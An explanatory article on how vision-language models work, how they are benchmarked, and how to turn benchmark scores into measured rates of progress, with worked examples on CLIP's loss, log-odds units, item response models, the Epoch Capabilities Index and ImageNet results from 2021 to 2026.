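# How fast vision-language models improve, and how to keep their evaluation valid

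## What vision-language models are and how they are tested

Vision-language models are AI systems that relate images to text. Some score how well a text fits an image, while others take images and text as input and write an answer. People use them to search photo collections, extract numbers from invoices and charts, and operate software from screenshots.

Many decisions about vision-language models have to last even though the models change quickly. A hospital that buys an image-reading system, or a regulator that assigns one to a risk class, usually relies on tests from a single date. Someone then has to estimate how much the models have improved since that date and how long today's result will hold. Both estimates depend on the type of model tested and on what the test required.

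The two main types of vision-language model are contrastive and generative. A contrastive model places images and texts in one shared space and scores how well they match. A generative model, as the term is used here, takes images and text and outputs text or actions. Many generative models contain the image encoder of a contrastive model, so this section describes contrastive models first.

### Contrastive models

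Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the standard example of a vision-language model, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two neural networks together on them. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The system scales both vectors to length one, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

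Training uses batches of N images with their N captions. Every image meets every caption, so the batch yields an N × N table of similarities in which only the N cells on the diagonal are true pairs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, in this form:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

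Here x_i is the vector of image i, y_i is the vector of its caption, and t is a multiplier that training also adjusts. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i among all the captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption i among all the images. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1.

A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoders give these (invented) similarities, and t is 10:

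| | "a sleeping cat" | "a bicycle" | "a harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Photo of a bicycle on a quay | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Photo of a harbour | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For the cat photo, the multiplied scores are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.17. The harbour photo gives the same result. For the bicycle photo, the right caption gets a probability of only 0.33, while "a harbour" gets 0.55. The loss is 1.10, about the same as for guessing at random among three captions. The average loss over the three rows is 0.48. The same calculation down the columns, from caption to image, gives the right photos probabilities of 0.84, 0.58 and 0.60, for an average loss of 0.41. The loss for the batch is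 the mean of the two averages, 0.445. Training then adjusts both encoders to lower this loss, mostly by moving the bicycle photo's vector towards "a bicycle" and away from "a harbour".

That correction is slightly unfair, since the photo does show a quay. The method assumes that every other image's caption is unrelated to this one, and Zhai and colleagues note that this assumption is usually noisy. The method still works at scale. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table contained more than a billion wrong pairings. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger batch is more likely to contain near misses, which make the matching task harder. SigLIP, a variant by Zhai and colleagues, treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question, so no cell's probability depends on the rest of its row or column. It did clearly better than the original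 loss in batches below about 16,000, and both losses gained little from batches above about 32,000.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Training the simpler model to match images with captions instead made it about four times more efficient.

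The trained model can sort images into classes it has no labelled examples for, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester lists the class names, and the text encoder turns each name into a vector. The image encoder turns the image into a vector too, and the model assigns the image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The tester can create a new classifier by changing the list of names.

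The wording of that list affects the score. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, and in a collection of pet photos the label "boxer" alone could mean an athlete as easily as a dog. Web captions are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." With the same encoders, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 such sentences added another 3.5.

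### Generative models

Most generative vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of this design. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces one vector per patch. The connector, a small network, converts each patch vector into the kind of vector the language model uses for its tokens (words and word pieces). The language model then processes the converted patches followed by the question, as if all of it were text, and writes an answer. In the paper's system, a connector with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) joins an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion, and only the connector is trained.

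Contrastively trained models were a natural choice for the image encoder, because their training already aligns image vectors with language. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model LLaVA, connected CLIP's image encoder to a language model with a single matrix multiplication. Other designs shorten the image input first. According to the survey in *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), the earlier model Flamingo compressed any image or video to 64 vectors, while LLaVA's successors kept every patch. The survey also describes the evidence on how much the connector matters as contradictory. Models also differ in how they pass the image to the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes models that receive the image as extra tokens in the prompt and one, LLaMA-3.2, whose internal layers access the image features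 separately.

Most developers then train all three parts together. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training stages for one of the Qwen team's model families. The encoder starts from SigLIP 2, a later contrastive model, and the connector merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token. The developers first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. They then trained all three parts on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, with progressively longer inputs.

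*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 210 small generative models built from 70 encoders and three language models. Encoders trained with text, especially the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families, consistently ranked highest, though the best one differed with the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) points out that contrastive training, which matches images with captions, favours general meaning and discards texture and fine spatial detail. Some developers have moved away from contrastive encoders. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as a model whose encoder learned from scratch by predicting the next token, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as systems with no separate encoder. In a controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal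 Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model matched a pretrained one, but a model without an encoder did worse, even when its language model was enlarged to compensate.

Progress in contrastive models carries over only partly to generative models. Yang and colleagues checked how well a standard test of encoders on their own, which fits a simple classifier to their output, predicted the performance of the finished generative models. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

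After learning to connect images with words, current models are trained further to reason at length before answering. The Qwen team trained first on worked solutions, then on the outputs of stronger models, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For their version, Lee and colleagues turned 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems into pictures, so that the language model could receive each problem only through the image. Half the reward depended on a correct result, a quarter on the right format and a quarter on the presence of any reasoning.

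Many models can also manipulate the image while they reason. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes two models, o3 and o4-mini, that crop, zoom and rotate a picture partway through a chain of reasoning. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes the same idea at Google as a loop in which the model makes a plan, writes and runs a short program on the image, and receives the altered image as new input. When asked to count the fingers on a hand, the model draws a numbered box around each one. Such models can process a picture several times, so they may be able to read a small serial number that they would miss in a single pass.

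### The main types of test

Contrastive models are usually tested on zero-shot classification. The best-known version of the test uses ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a fixed set of test photographs. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) explains the test's two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices.

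In image-text retrieval, a model searches a collection for the image that matches a caption, or for the caption that matches an image. The two directions can give different results even with the same encoders. In the worked example, searching by caption always finds the right photo, but searching by photo finds the right caption for only two of the three photos. One encoder that Bolya and colleagues tested on the MS-COCO collection scored 49.4 from text to image and 66.8 from image to text, so a retrieval score is hard to interpret unless the direction is given.

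The basic test for generative models is answering questions about images. The model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What colour is the bus?", and writes a short answer or picks an option. Some test sets, such as POPE, check whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture.

Exam questions with figures also test subject knowledge and reasoning. MMMU, which covers many university disciplines, is the usual example. Most questions are multiple choice, so the lowest meaningful score is well above zero. Lee and colleagues put random guessing at 26.4% on the MMMU questions they used.

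Document and chart reading depends on image resolution because models must make out small print and layout. In results from Yang and colleagues, raising the input from 256 to 384 pixels, with the encoder design and language model held constant, lifted the score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 15.9 to 24.6. The score on general questions about photographs stayed at 68.1. Averaging the two scores would suggest a modest gain on both kinds of test, when only document reading improved.

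The tests that most resemble real work are tasks done on a computer screen. The model receives a goal and a screenshot, clicks or types, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. Benchmarks such as OSWorld then check the state of the machine, for instance whether the right file exists. If the model misreads the screen early on, all its later steps can be wrong.

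### Benchmark, frontier, harness and score ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it never falls. It describes only the leading model, and a cheaper or older model may score far lower.

A model's score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is everything the tester adds: the prompts, the tools, the limits on steps or length, and the code that extracts an answer from the output. Lee and colleagues fully describe the harness for their largest models. It sets the reasoning effort, the amount of randomness in the output and a cap of 131,072 tokens, and it runs each test a second time without the images. If the code can't find an answer in the output, it picks an option at random. On questions with several images, 44.5% of one model's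 responses contained no readable answer, so nearly half of its recorded answers to those questions were random picks.

Other parts of the harness can change a score as easily. Doshi reports that letting Gemini 3 Flash run code raised its results on most vision benchmarks by 5 to 10%. OpenAI revised o3's published results on three benchmarks because the original evaluation was run without a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. Two scores from different dates are therefore comparable only if the harness stayed the same, or if the tester counts the tools as part of the product and says so.

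The score ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. It is below 100% when some answer keys are wrong or ambiguous. If 5 keys in 100 are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, so a model at 90% can gain only 5 more points rather than 10. The harness can lower the ceiling further. If a tester enters both of ImageNet's "crane" classes, the bird and the machine, as just "crane", they get the same text vector, and the model can't choose between them however good its image encoder is. With 1,000 classes of equal size, this lowers the ceiling by only about a tenth of a point, but a set with many such names would lower it more, and equally for every model, including those that had learned the difference.

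## Turning test scores into a rate of change

To measure how fast models improve, a tester needs scores from several models on the same test at different dates. The steps are to choose a test, use the same harness for every model, date each model by its release, keep only the frontier models, choose a unit, fit a line and state the error. Mistakes in the early steps do the most harm because they don't show in the final figure.

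### Collecting comparable scores

A test measures little change between models that all fail nearly every item or all get nearly every item right, because their scores will be almost the same however much the models differ. The usual mistake is to pick a test that suits today's models and then apply it to models from three years ago, which were all guessing. Testers also overlook changes in the test itself. A version with corrected answers is a different test, so its scores belong in a separate series.

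The harness should stay the same for every model in the series. In practice, people often build a series from whatever scores they can find, mixing developers' own results with independent ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and labels the sources of its recent scores. The April 2026 score for GPT-5.5, 85.1%, is OpenAI's own, while the July scores for four newer models, between 93% and 97%, are independent. Some of the jump between April and July may therefore come from the change of tester.

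Even a single tester can change the harness by accident, for instance by giving newer models more tools or more time to reason. One table from Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI tests and collects the results of others, lists the February 2025 release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 66, 77 and 80% on the same set of graduate science questions, presumably because the amount of reasoning varied. A series that used the lowest setting for one model and the highest for the next could show 14 points of progress where there was none. If the settings can't be held fixed, a tester can use each model's best setting, which measures what users could get at each date.

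Each model should be plotted at its public release date. People often use the date of the test or leaderboard entry instead, which makes an old model look new. Sources also disagree about release dates. Kaliaperumal gives 1 July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI gives 9 June. A three-week difference hardly matters in a trend over several years, but it can distort one fitted to six months of data.

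The next step is to keep only the models that beat every earlier one when they came out. Otherwise the trend mixes the best models with small, cheap ones, and several small releases can pull the average down while the frontier advances. But this method keeps the highest of many noisy scores, so one lucky result can set a record that stands for months. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating the level that 98% of models stay below, but it had results from thousands of models.

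Records also arrive unevenly. GPT-4 led Epoch's general index, described below, for almost a year from March 2023, but each later record up to June 2026 lasted less than four months. If every record counts as one data point, periods with many records get more weight than periods with few. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore repeats its analysis on a daily series that rises in a straight line from each record to the next, and again on only the main numbered releases of three developers. Its broad conclusions held for every version of the data.

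### Choosing the unit

Suppose that the frontier on some test stands at 60%, 80% and 90% in three successive years. These invented scores give a different picture of progress in each unit:

| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change to year 2 | Change to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 80% | 90% | +20 points | +10 points |
| Share wrong | 40% | 20% | 10% | halved | halved |
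| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 | +0.98 | +0.81 |
| Log-odds, ceiling 95% | 0.54 | 1.67 | 2.89 | +1.13 | +1.22 |
| Log-odds, ceiling 95%, guessing 25% | 0.00 | 1.30 | 2.56 | +1.30 | +1.27 |

Progress slowed by half in percentage points, but it was steady when measured by the error rate, which halved both times. The error rate is the better guide for someone who has to find and correct a model's mistakes, since that work falls by the same proportion each year.

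Log-odds are the logarithm of the share of answers right divided by the share wrong. At 60% the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. The odds rise to 4 to 1 at 80% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so the second increase is a slightly smaller multiple than the first. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, starting slowly, climbing fast through the middle and flattening near the top. Log-odds are useful because they turn an S-curve of the standard (logistic) form into a straight line, so any remaining bend is more likely to be a real change of pace.

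That holds only if the curve's top and bottom are in the right place. With a guessing floor g and a score ceiling c, the log-odds of a score p become:

$$\ln\frac{p-g}{c-p}$$

The plain version assumes a floor g of 0 and a ceiling c of 100%. With a ceiling of 95%, the last few points count for more, and the yearly gain rises from 1.13 in the first year to 1.22 in the second. If every question also has four options, g is 25%, and the two gains are almost equal. The same three scores can support a claim that progress slowed, held steady or sped up. Testers should choose the unit, floor and ceiling before looking at the trend, and publish the raw scores so that others can redo the calculation.

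The correction for the ceiling can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. A perfect model would have scored 57%, so a raw score of 40% corrects to about 70%. Wrong labels in ImageNet cause the same problem for contrastive models. If a model scores above the estimated ceiling, the formula has no solution. Either the estimate was too low, or the model has learned to reproduce wrong answers from the key.

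### Fitting the line and stating the error

The tester then plots log-odds against release date and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope is the gain in log-odds per year. Kaliaperumal fitted 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of solving a task multiplied by about 5.8 a year, a gain of 1.76 in log-odds. The R² was 0.78, meaning that the line accounts for 78% of the variation in log-odds. R² doesn't measure the uncertainty in the slope, so the slope still needs a margin of error.

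High scores strongly influence such a line. A rise from 96 to 97% adds 0.30 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50 to 51% adds 0.04. Near the top, a few errors in the answer key or a small change in the harness can therefore shift the measured rate more than a real improvement in the middle of the range would.

The number of test items sets a minimum for the error in a score. If the invented test has 1,000 items, a score of 90% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about one point. In the table, the second log-odds gain, calculated without a ceiling, was 0.17 smaller than the first. If the three results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is 0.20, so the apparent slowdown could be due to chance. Uncertainty about the harness and the ceiling adds further error, which published margins usually leave out.

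Claims that progress has sped up need particular care. Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting a doubling of the pace and tested it on simulated data. When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, it detected a real doubling within two to three months. But when the simulations contained no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

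### Putting different tests on one scale

Few tests stay informative for more than a few years, so a long series usually has to combine several. An item response model makes this possible. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item from the record of who got what right. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability p of a right answer as:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

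Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. The model has an even chance of answering correctly when the two are equal. The log-odds of a right answer are θ − z, so abilities are in the same unit as the trend lines above.

A small example shows how two tests end up on one scale. Suppose that all the items within each test are equally hard. Model A took only the old test, model C took only the new one, and model B took both:

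| | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | not taken | 0.41 |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Model C | not taken | 60% | 1.79 |

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the tester can set the old test's difficulty at zero. Model B's 80% on that test then means an ability of 1.39. B got half of the new test right, so the new test's difficulty must also be 1.39. Model C's 60% on the new test means its ability is 0.41 above that difficulty, or 1.79 (added before rounding). Models A and C have the same raw score, but C's odds of success on any item are four times A's. The formula predicts that C would have scored 86% on the old test.

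The comparison depends entirely on model B. If B's developers had trained it on questions like those in the old test and it had scored 90% there, the new test's estimated difficulty would have risen to 2.20. Model C's estimated ability would then have risen to 2.60, even with the same answers. A sound link between two tests therefore needs many models that took both.

In a real fit, every item has its own difficulty, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded answers. *MathVista MINI*, a page from the Stanford laboratory AIMS, presents such records for a test of 1,000 mathematics questions about pictures. The records contain 253,207 answers by 263 models, out of a possible 263,000. The laboratory fitted the Rasch formula to 80% of these answers and used it to predict the rest.

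The formula's AUC on the hidden portion was 0.849. This means that for a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from that portion, the formula gives the right one the higher probability about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC on the answers used for the fit was 0.853, so the formula did almost as well on answers it had not been fitted to. One number per model and one per question were enough to predict most of the pattern of right and wrong answers.

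The hidden answers came from the same models and questions as the rest, so the check measures how well the formula fills gaps, which is easier than forecasting a future model's results. The basic formula also makes no allowance for guessing, although some MathVista questions are multiple choice. A high difficulty value doesn't show whether a question is hard because of the picture or the mathematics. Still, plotting the 263 abilities against release dates would give an assessor a rate of progress that accounts for each question's difficulty.

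### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats whole benchmarks as single items. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. Where the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark soon saturates. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

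Epoch AI publishes the scores on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A single score has no meaning, but Epoch intends equal differences to represent equally impressive gains, which is hard to verify. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found unequal steps in a different measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

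The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch leaves out models that have fewer than four scores or were released before 2023. For each benchmark, it uses a model's best score across settings, such as the amount of reasoning, after correcting for guessing and known errors in the answer key. Some scores, mostly on older benchmarks, come from the developers, who may have published only favorable results. Epoch counters this bias with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

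Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (those trained to reason at length) appeared in September 2024. For models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set records, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. To find the margin of error, Epoch recalculated the index 500 times on resampled data and refitted the line each time. Individual scores are also uncertain. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, has 162.5 points with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

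Other estimates of the recent rate are close to this one. Ho and colleagues found 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points on the published one. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found 15 points a year after April 2024 and 8 before. The estimates differ more on how sharply the pace changed. In its April 2026 report, Epoch found that several accelerating curves fitted the data about equally well, and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

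The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. In an extreme case from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, the pace rose by a factor of 1.86 if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it came at the next Opus model. A late bend leaves few models for estimating the second slope.

The estimate of 14 points a year predates November 2026, when Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model, which works with a range of plausible values for each quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models.

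Very little of the index concerns vision. Only four of the 59 benchmarks clearly depend on images: GeoBench (working out where a photograph was taken), the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), and two versions of OSWorld, the computer tasks described earlier. A few others, such as ScienceQA, include some questions with pictures. MMMU, DocVQA and POPE are absent. The 2025 version had five clearly visual benchmarks out of 38, so their share has fallen from 13% to 7%. Their share of the influence on the index may differ, because it depends on each benchmark's slope and on how many models were tested on it. The index can't include contrastive models, because they don't write answers.

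As a result, a model can improve a lot on the index without getting better at a visual task. GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, has 127 points, and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, has 144. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier at the current pace. Yet on VPCT, which tests the understanding of simple physical scenes, they score 34% and 33% in Epoch's table.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on GeoBench, where Google's Gemini models did better than expected from their general capability and several Claude models did worse. On a coding benchmark, some Claude models did better than expected. They take this as weak evidence that the developers concentrate on different skills. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two factors explained most of the differences in scores, general capability and a tendency to be strong at coding but weak at vision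 and mathematics.

The index is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast general-purpose models are advancing, but a poor one to how fast they are improving at reading scans or invoices. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but its *Overview* and later pages list none for vision. An assessor could build one, since the method works on any set of benchmarks on which enough of the same models have been tested.

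### Extrapolating and testing the forecast

Extrapolation extends the fitted line past the last result, and the choice of unit matters even more for this than for describing past results. A straight line through the invented scores of 60, 80 and 90% predicts an impossible 107% for the fourth year. A line fitted in plain log-odds predicts 95.8%, or 93.4% if the log-odds are adjusted for a ceiling of 95%.

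Back-testing shows how far to trust a forecasting method. A tester hides the latest year of data, fits the line to the rest and compares its prediction with the hidden results. In a back-test of the index using Epoch's published scores, a line fitted to the six reasoning models that set records up to August 2025 rises 14.0 points a year and predicts a score of 162.0 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Epoch dates to that day, has 162.5.

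The same exercise fails badly one period earlier. The five record-setting models from March 2023 to June 2024 give a rate of only 2.3 points a year, and their line reaches 131 in August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scores 150. Much of the error comes from GPT-4, whose score was so high for its time that the following year looks almost flat. Without GPT-4, the rate is 11.5 points a year and the forecast is 143. That is still too low, because reasoning models arrived in the meantime and the earlier data gave no sign of them.

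Neither check fully excludes later data, because Epoch estimates all the scores together and results from 2026 have slightly altered the values for 2024. A stricter test would use a copy of the data saved at the cut-off date. Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their 2025 data, with the cut-off at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. Their line slightly underpredicted the following year's results, which again shows how much the projection depends on the models included in the fit.

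One back-test can succeed by luck, so running many is better. For its April 2026 report, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly on their errors in predictions up to six months ahead. On three of four measures of capability, a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. That result partly depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in September 2024 could have seen that a new kind of model had appeared but would have had too few examples to fit a line to them.

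Forecasts are also more reliable for some skills than for others. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves that estimate the score 98% of models stay below for a given amount of training computing power, and checked them against models from the following months. On four of six text benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In the earliest comparison for mathematics, more newer models than expected scored above the curve, because better training methods had raised the scores achievable with a given amount of computing power.

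Epoch's table of VPCT scores allows a small back-test on images. The record was 34% in July 2024 (GPT-4o mini), 40% in November (GPT-4o) and 45% in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). A line fitted to these three results predicts 53% for August 2025, whether the fit uses percentage points or log-odds. GPT-5 scored 66% that month. Adding the two records from April 2025, 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58% for o4-mini, raises the forecast to 60%.

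The February forecast was 13 points too low after a little over five months, and the April forecast was 6 points too low after less than four. Noise could explain part of the April miss, since the table also contains a GPT-5 result of 63%, but the February miss is too large for that explanation. Someone who relied in February 2025 on models staying below 60% on this test until the autumn would have been wrong by August, even though the line fitted all the earlier records closely.

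## Contrastive models: measuring gains from 2021 to 2026

The usual measure of progress for contrastive models is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The best score rose by about ten points between early 2021 and mid-2022 and has risen very little since. Several other measures kept improving, so whether these models seem to have stalled depends largely on the test.

### The ImageNet series

The table includes CLIP's original score and five scores from a comparison by Bolya and colleagues, who built Perception Encoder at Meta. The remaining score is one that Mishra, Lin and colleagues report for their own model in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026).

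| Model | Released | Image encoder, parameters | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | early 2021 | 0.3 billion | about 76% |
| BASIC | late 2021 | 2.4 billion | 85.7% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 1.0 billion | 86.3% |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 21.7 billion | 85.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 1.1 billion | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 1.9 billion | 85.4% |
| Xray-Visual | 2026 | 0.8 billion | 83.3% |

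The error rate fell from 24% to 13.7% in little more than a year, and no later model in the table has a lower rate. The table omits a 2023 result, cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which Lion, a different rule for updating a model's parameters during training, raised BASIC's accuracy by 2 points. That would put BASIC near 88%, so the best accuracy may have risen about two points after CoCa, but not since 2023.

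The 2026 score comes from a mid-sized model trained to imitate a larger one, so other models of that year may well have done better. The model's developers also advertise 89.3% on ImageNet, but that figure comes from a linear probe, which fits a simple classifier to the encoder's output using ImageNet's labelled training images. Adding it to the zero-shot series would create a false gain of four points over Perception Encoder, which scores 89.2% on the developers' own linear probe.

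Developers can also use different class names and sentence templates, which makes their scores harder to compare. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* by testing five downloadable models with the same class names and the same seven templates. CLIP scored 77.0%, the best model from 2023 (a version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP) scored 84.4%, and SigLIP 2 scored 85.0%. More than seven of the eight points gained over four years came by 2023.

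### What did improve

The two leading models of 2025 took different routes. SigLIP 2 adds other training tasks to the matching of images with captions, such as describing parts of an image and learning from images without text. Perception Encoder relies on contrastive training alone. Its developers trained it on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. Both models score below CoCa on ImageNet but above it on most of the other tests in Bolya and colleagues' comparison:

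| Test | CoCa (2022) | SigLIP 2 (2025) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| ObjectNet | 82.7 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| ImageNet-Adversarial | 90.2 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| MS-COCO, caption to image | 51.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| MS-COCO, image to caption | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.4 |

ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, and ImageNet-Adversarial contains photographs that fooled an older classifier. The error rate on ObjectNet fell by about a third between CoCa and Perception Encoder. LiT-22B had already achieved most of that gain in 2023, scoring 87.6%, but its encoder was more than ten times as large as Perception Encoder's. Accuracy on sketches didn't improve.

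Much of the gain in retrieval came from better captions. Before it was trained on videos, Perception Encoder scored 53.1 on caption-to-image retrieval, two points above CoCa. Training on videos added five points, which Bolya and colleagues attribute to the detail and accuracy of the captions.

Progress on fine-grained classes was uneven. The average over eight such tests rose from 80.5% for DFN, a model from 2023, to 83.7% for Perception Encoder. This average understates the gains on harder tests because it includes food, flowers and pets, where scores were already above 90% and barely changed. Accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken rose from 37.9% to 57.6%, and accuracy at naming aircraft types rose from 72.5% to 78.2%.

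Small models improved too. Among encoders with about 0.1 billion parameters and the same input resolution, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% for SigLIP in 2023 to 78.4% for Perception Encoder in 2025. Accuracy on ImageNet-Adversarial rose from 45.1% to 62.4%. The small Perception Encoder beats the best CLIP model of 2021, whose image encoder is about three times its size. Part of its accuracy comes from a short final stage of training to imitate a larger Perception Encoder, so a developer needs the large model first.

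BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B were trained on JFT-3B, a private Google collection that Bolya and colleagues think was probably tuned for ImageNet. SigLIP 2 also depends on private Google data. Perception Encoder averages 86.6% on ImageNet and five related tests, against 85.7% for CoCa, and its developers say it is the first model in over three years to lead without Google's data. However, they chose their training methods using the average on those same six tests, which may inflate the result. SigLIP 2 scores nearly the same as Perception Encoder on ObjectNet, which suggests that the improvement on that test is real.

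### Savings in computing and data

A model may score higher only because its developer used more data or computation to train it. To isolate the effect of better methods, Bolya and colleagues fixed the training data at 2.3 billion image-text pairs and the computation at about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They started from a standard CLIP design with a mid-sized encoder and changed one thing at a time.

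Their largest reduction in computation came from starting training with small images. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide has 16 × 16, or 256, patches, while one 154 pixels wide has 121 and one 98 pixels wide has 49. Splitting the training equally among the three sizes gives an average of 142 patches, 55% of the number at 224 pixels. The developers report that this halved the computation without lowering performance.

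They used the savings for larger batches and more training examples, then made further changes. Five changes, from the larger batches to a new way of combining the patch vectors, raised the ImageNet score by 2.1 points and the average of the six tests by 5.0. Better training methods therefore helped more with unusual images than with ordinary ones, which fits the pattern in finished models' scores.

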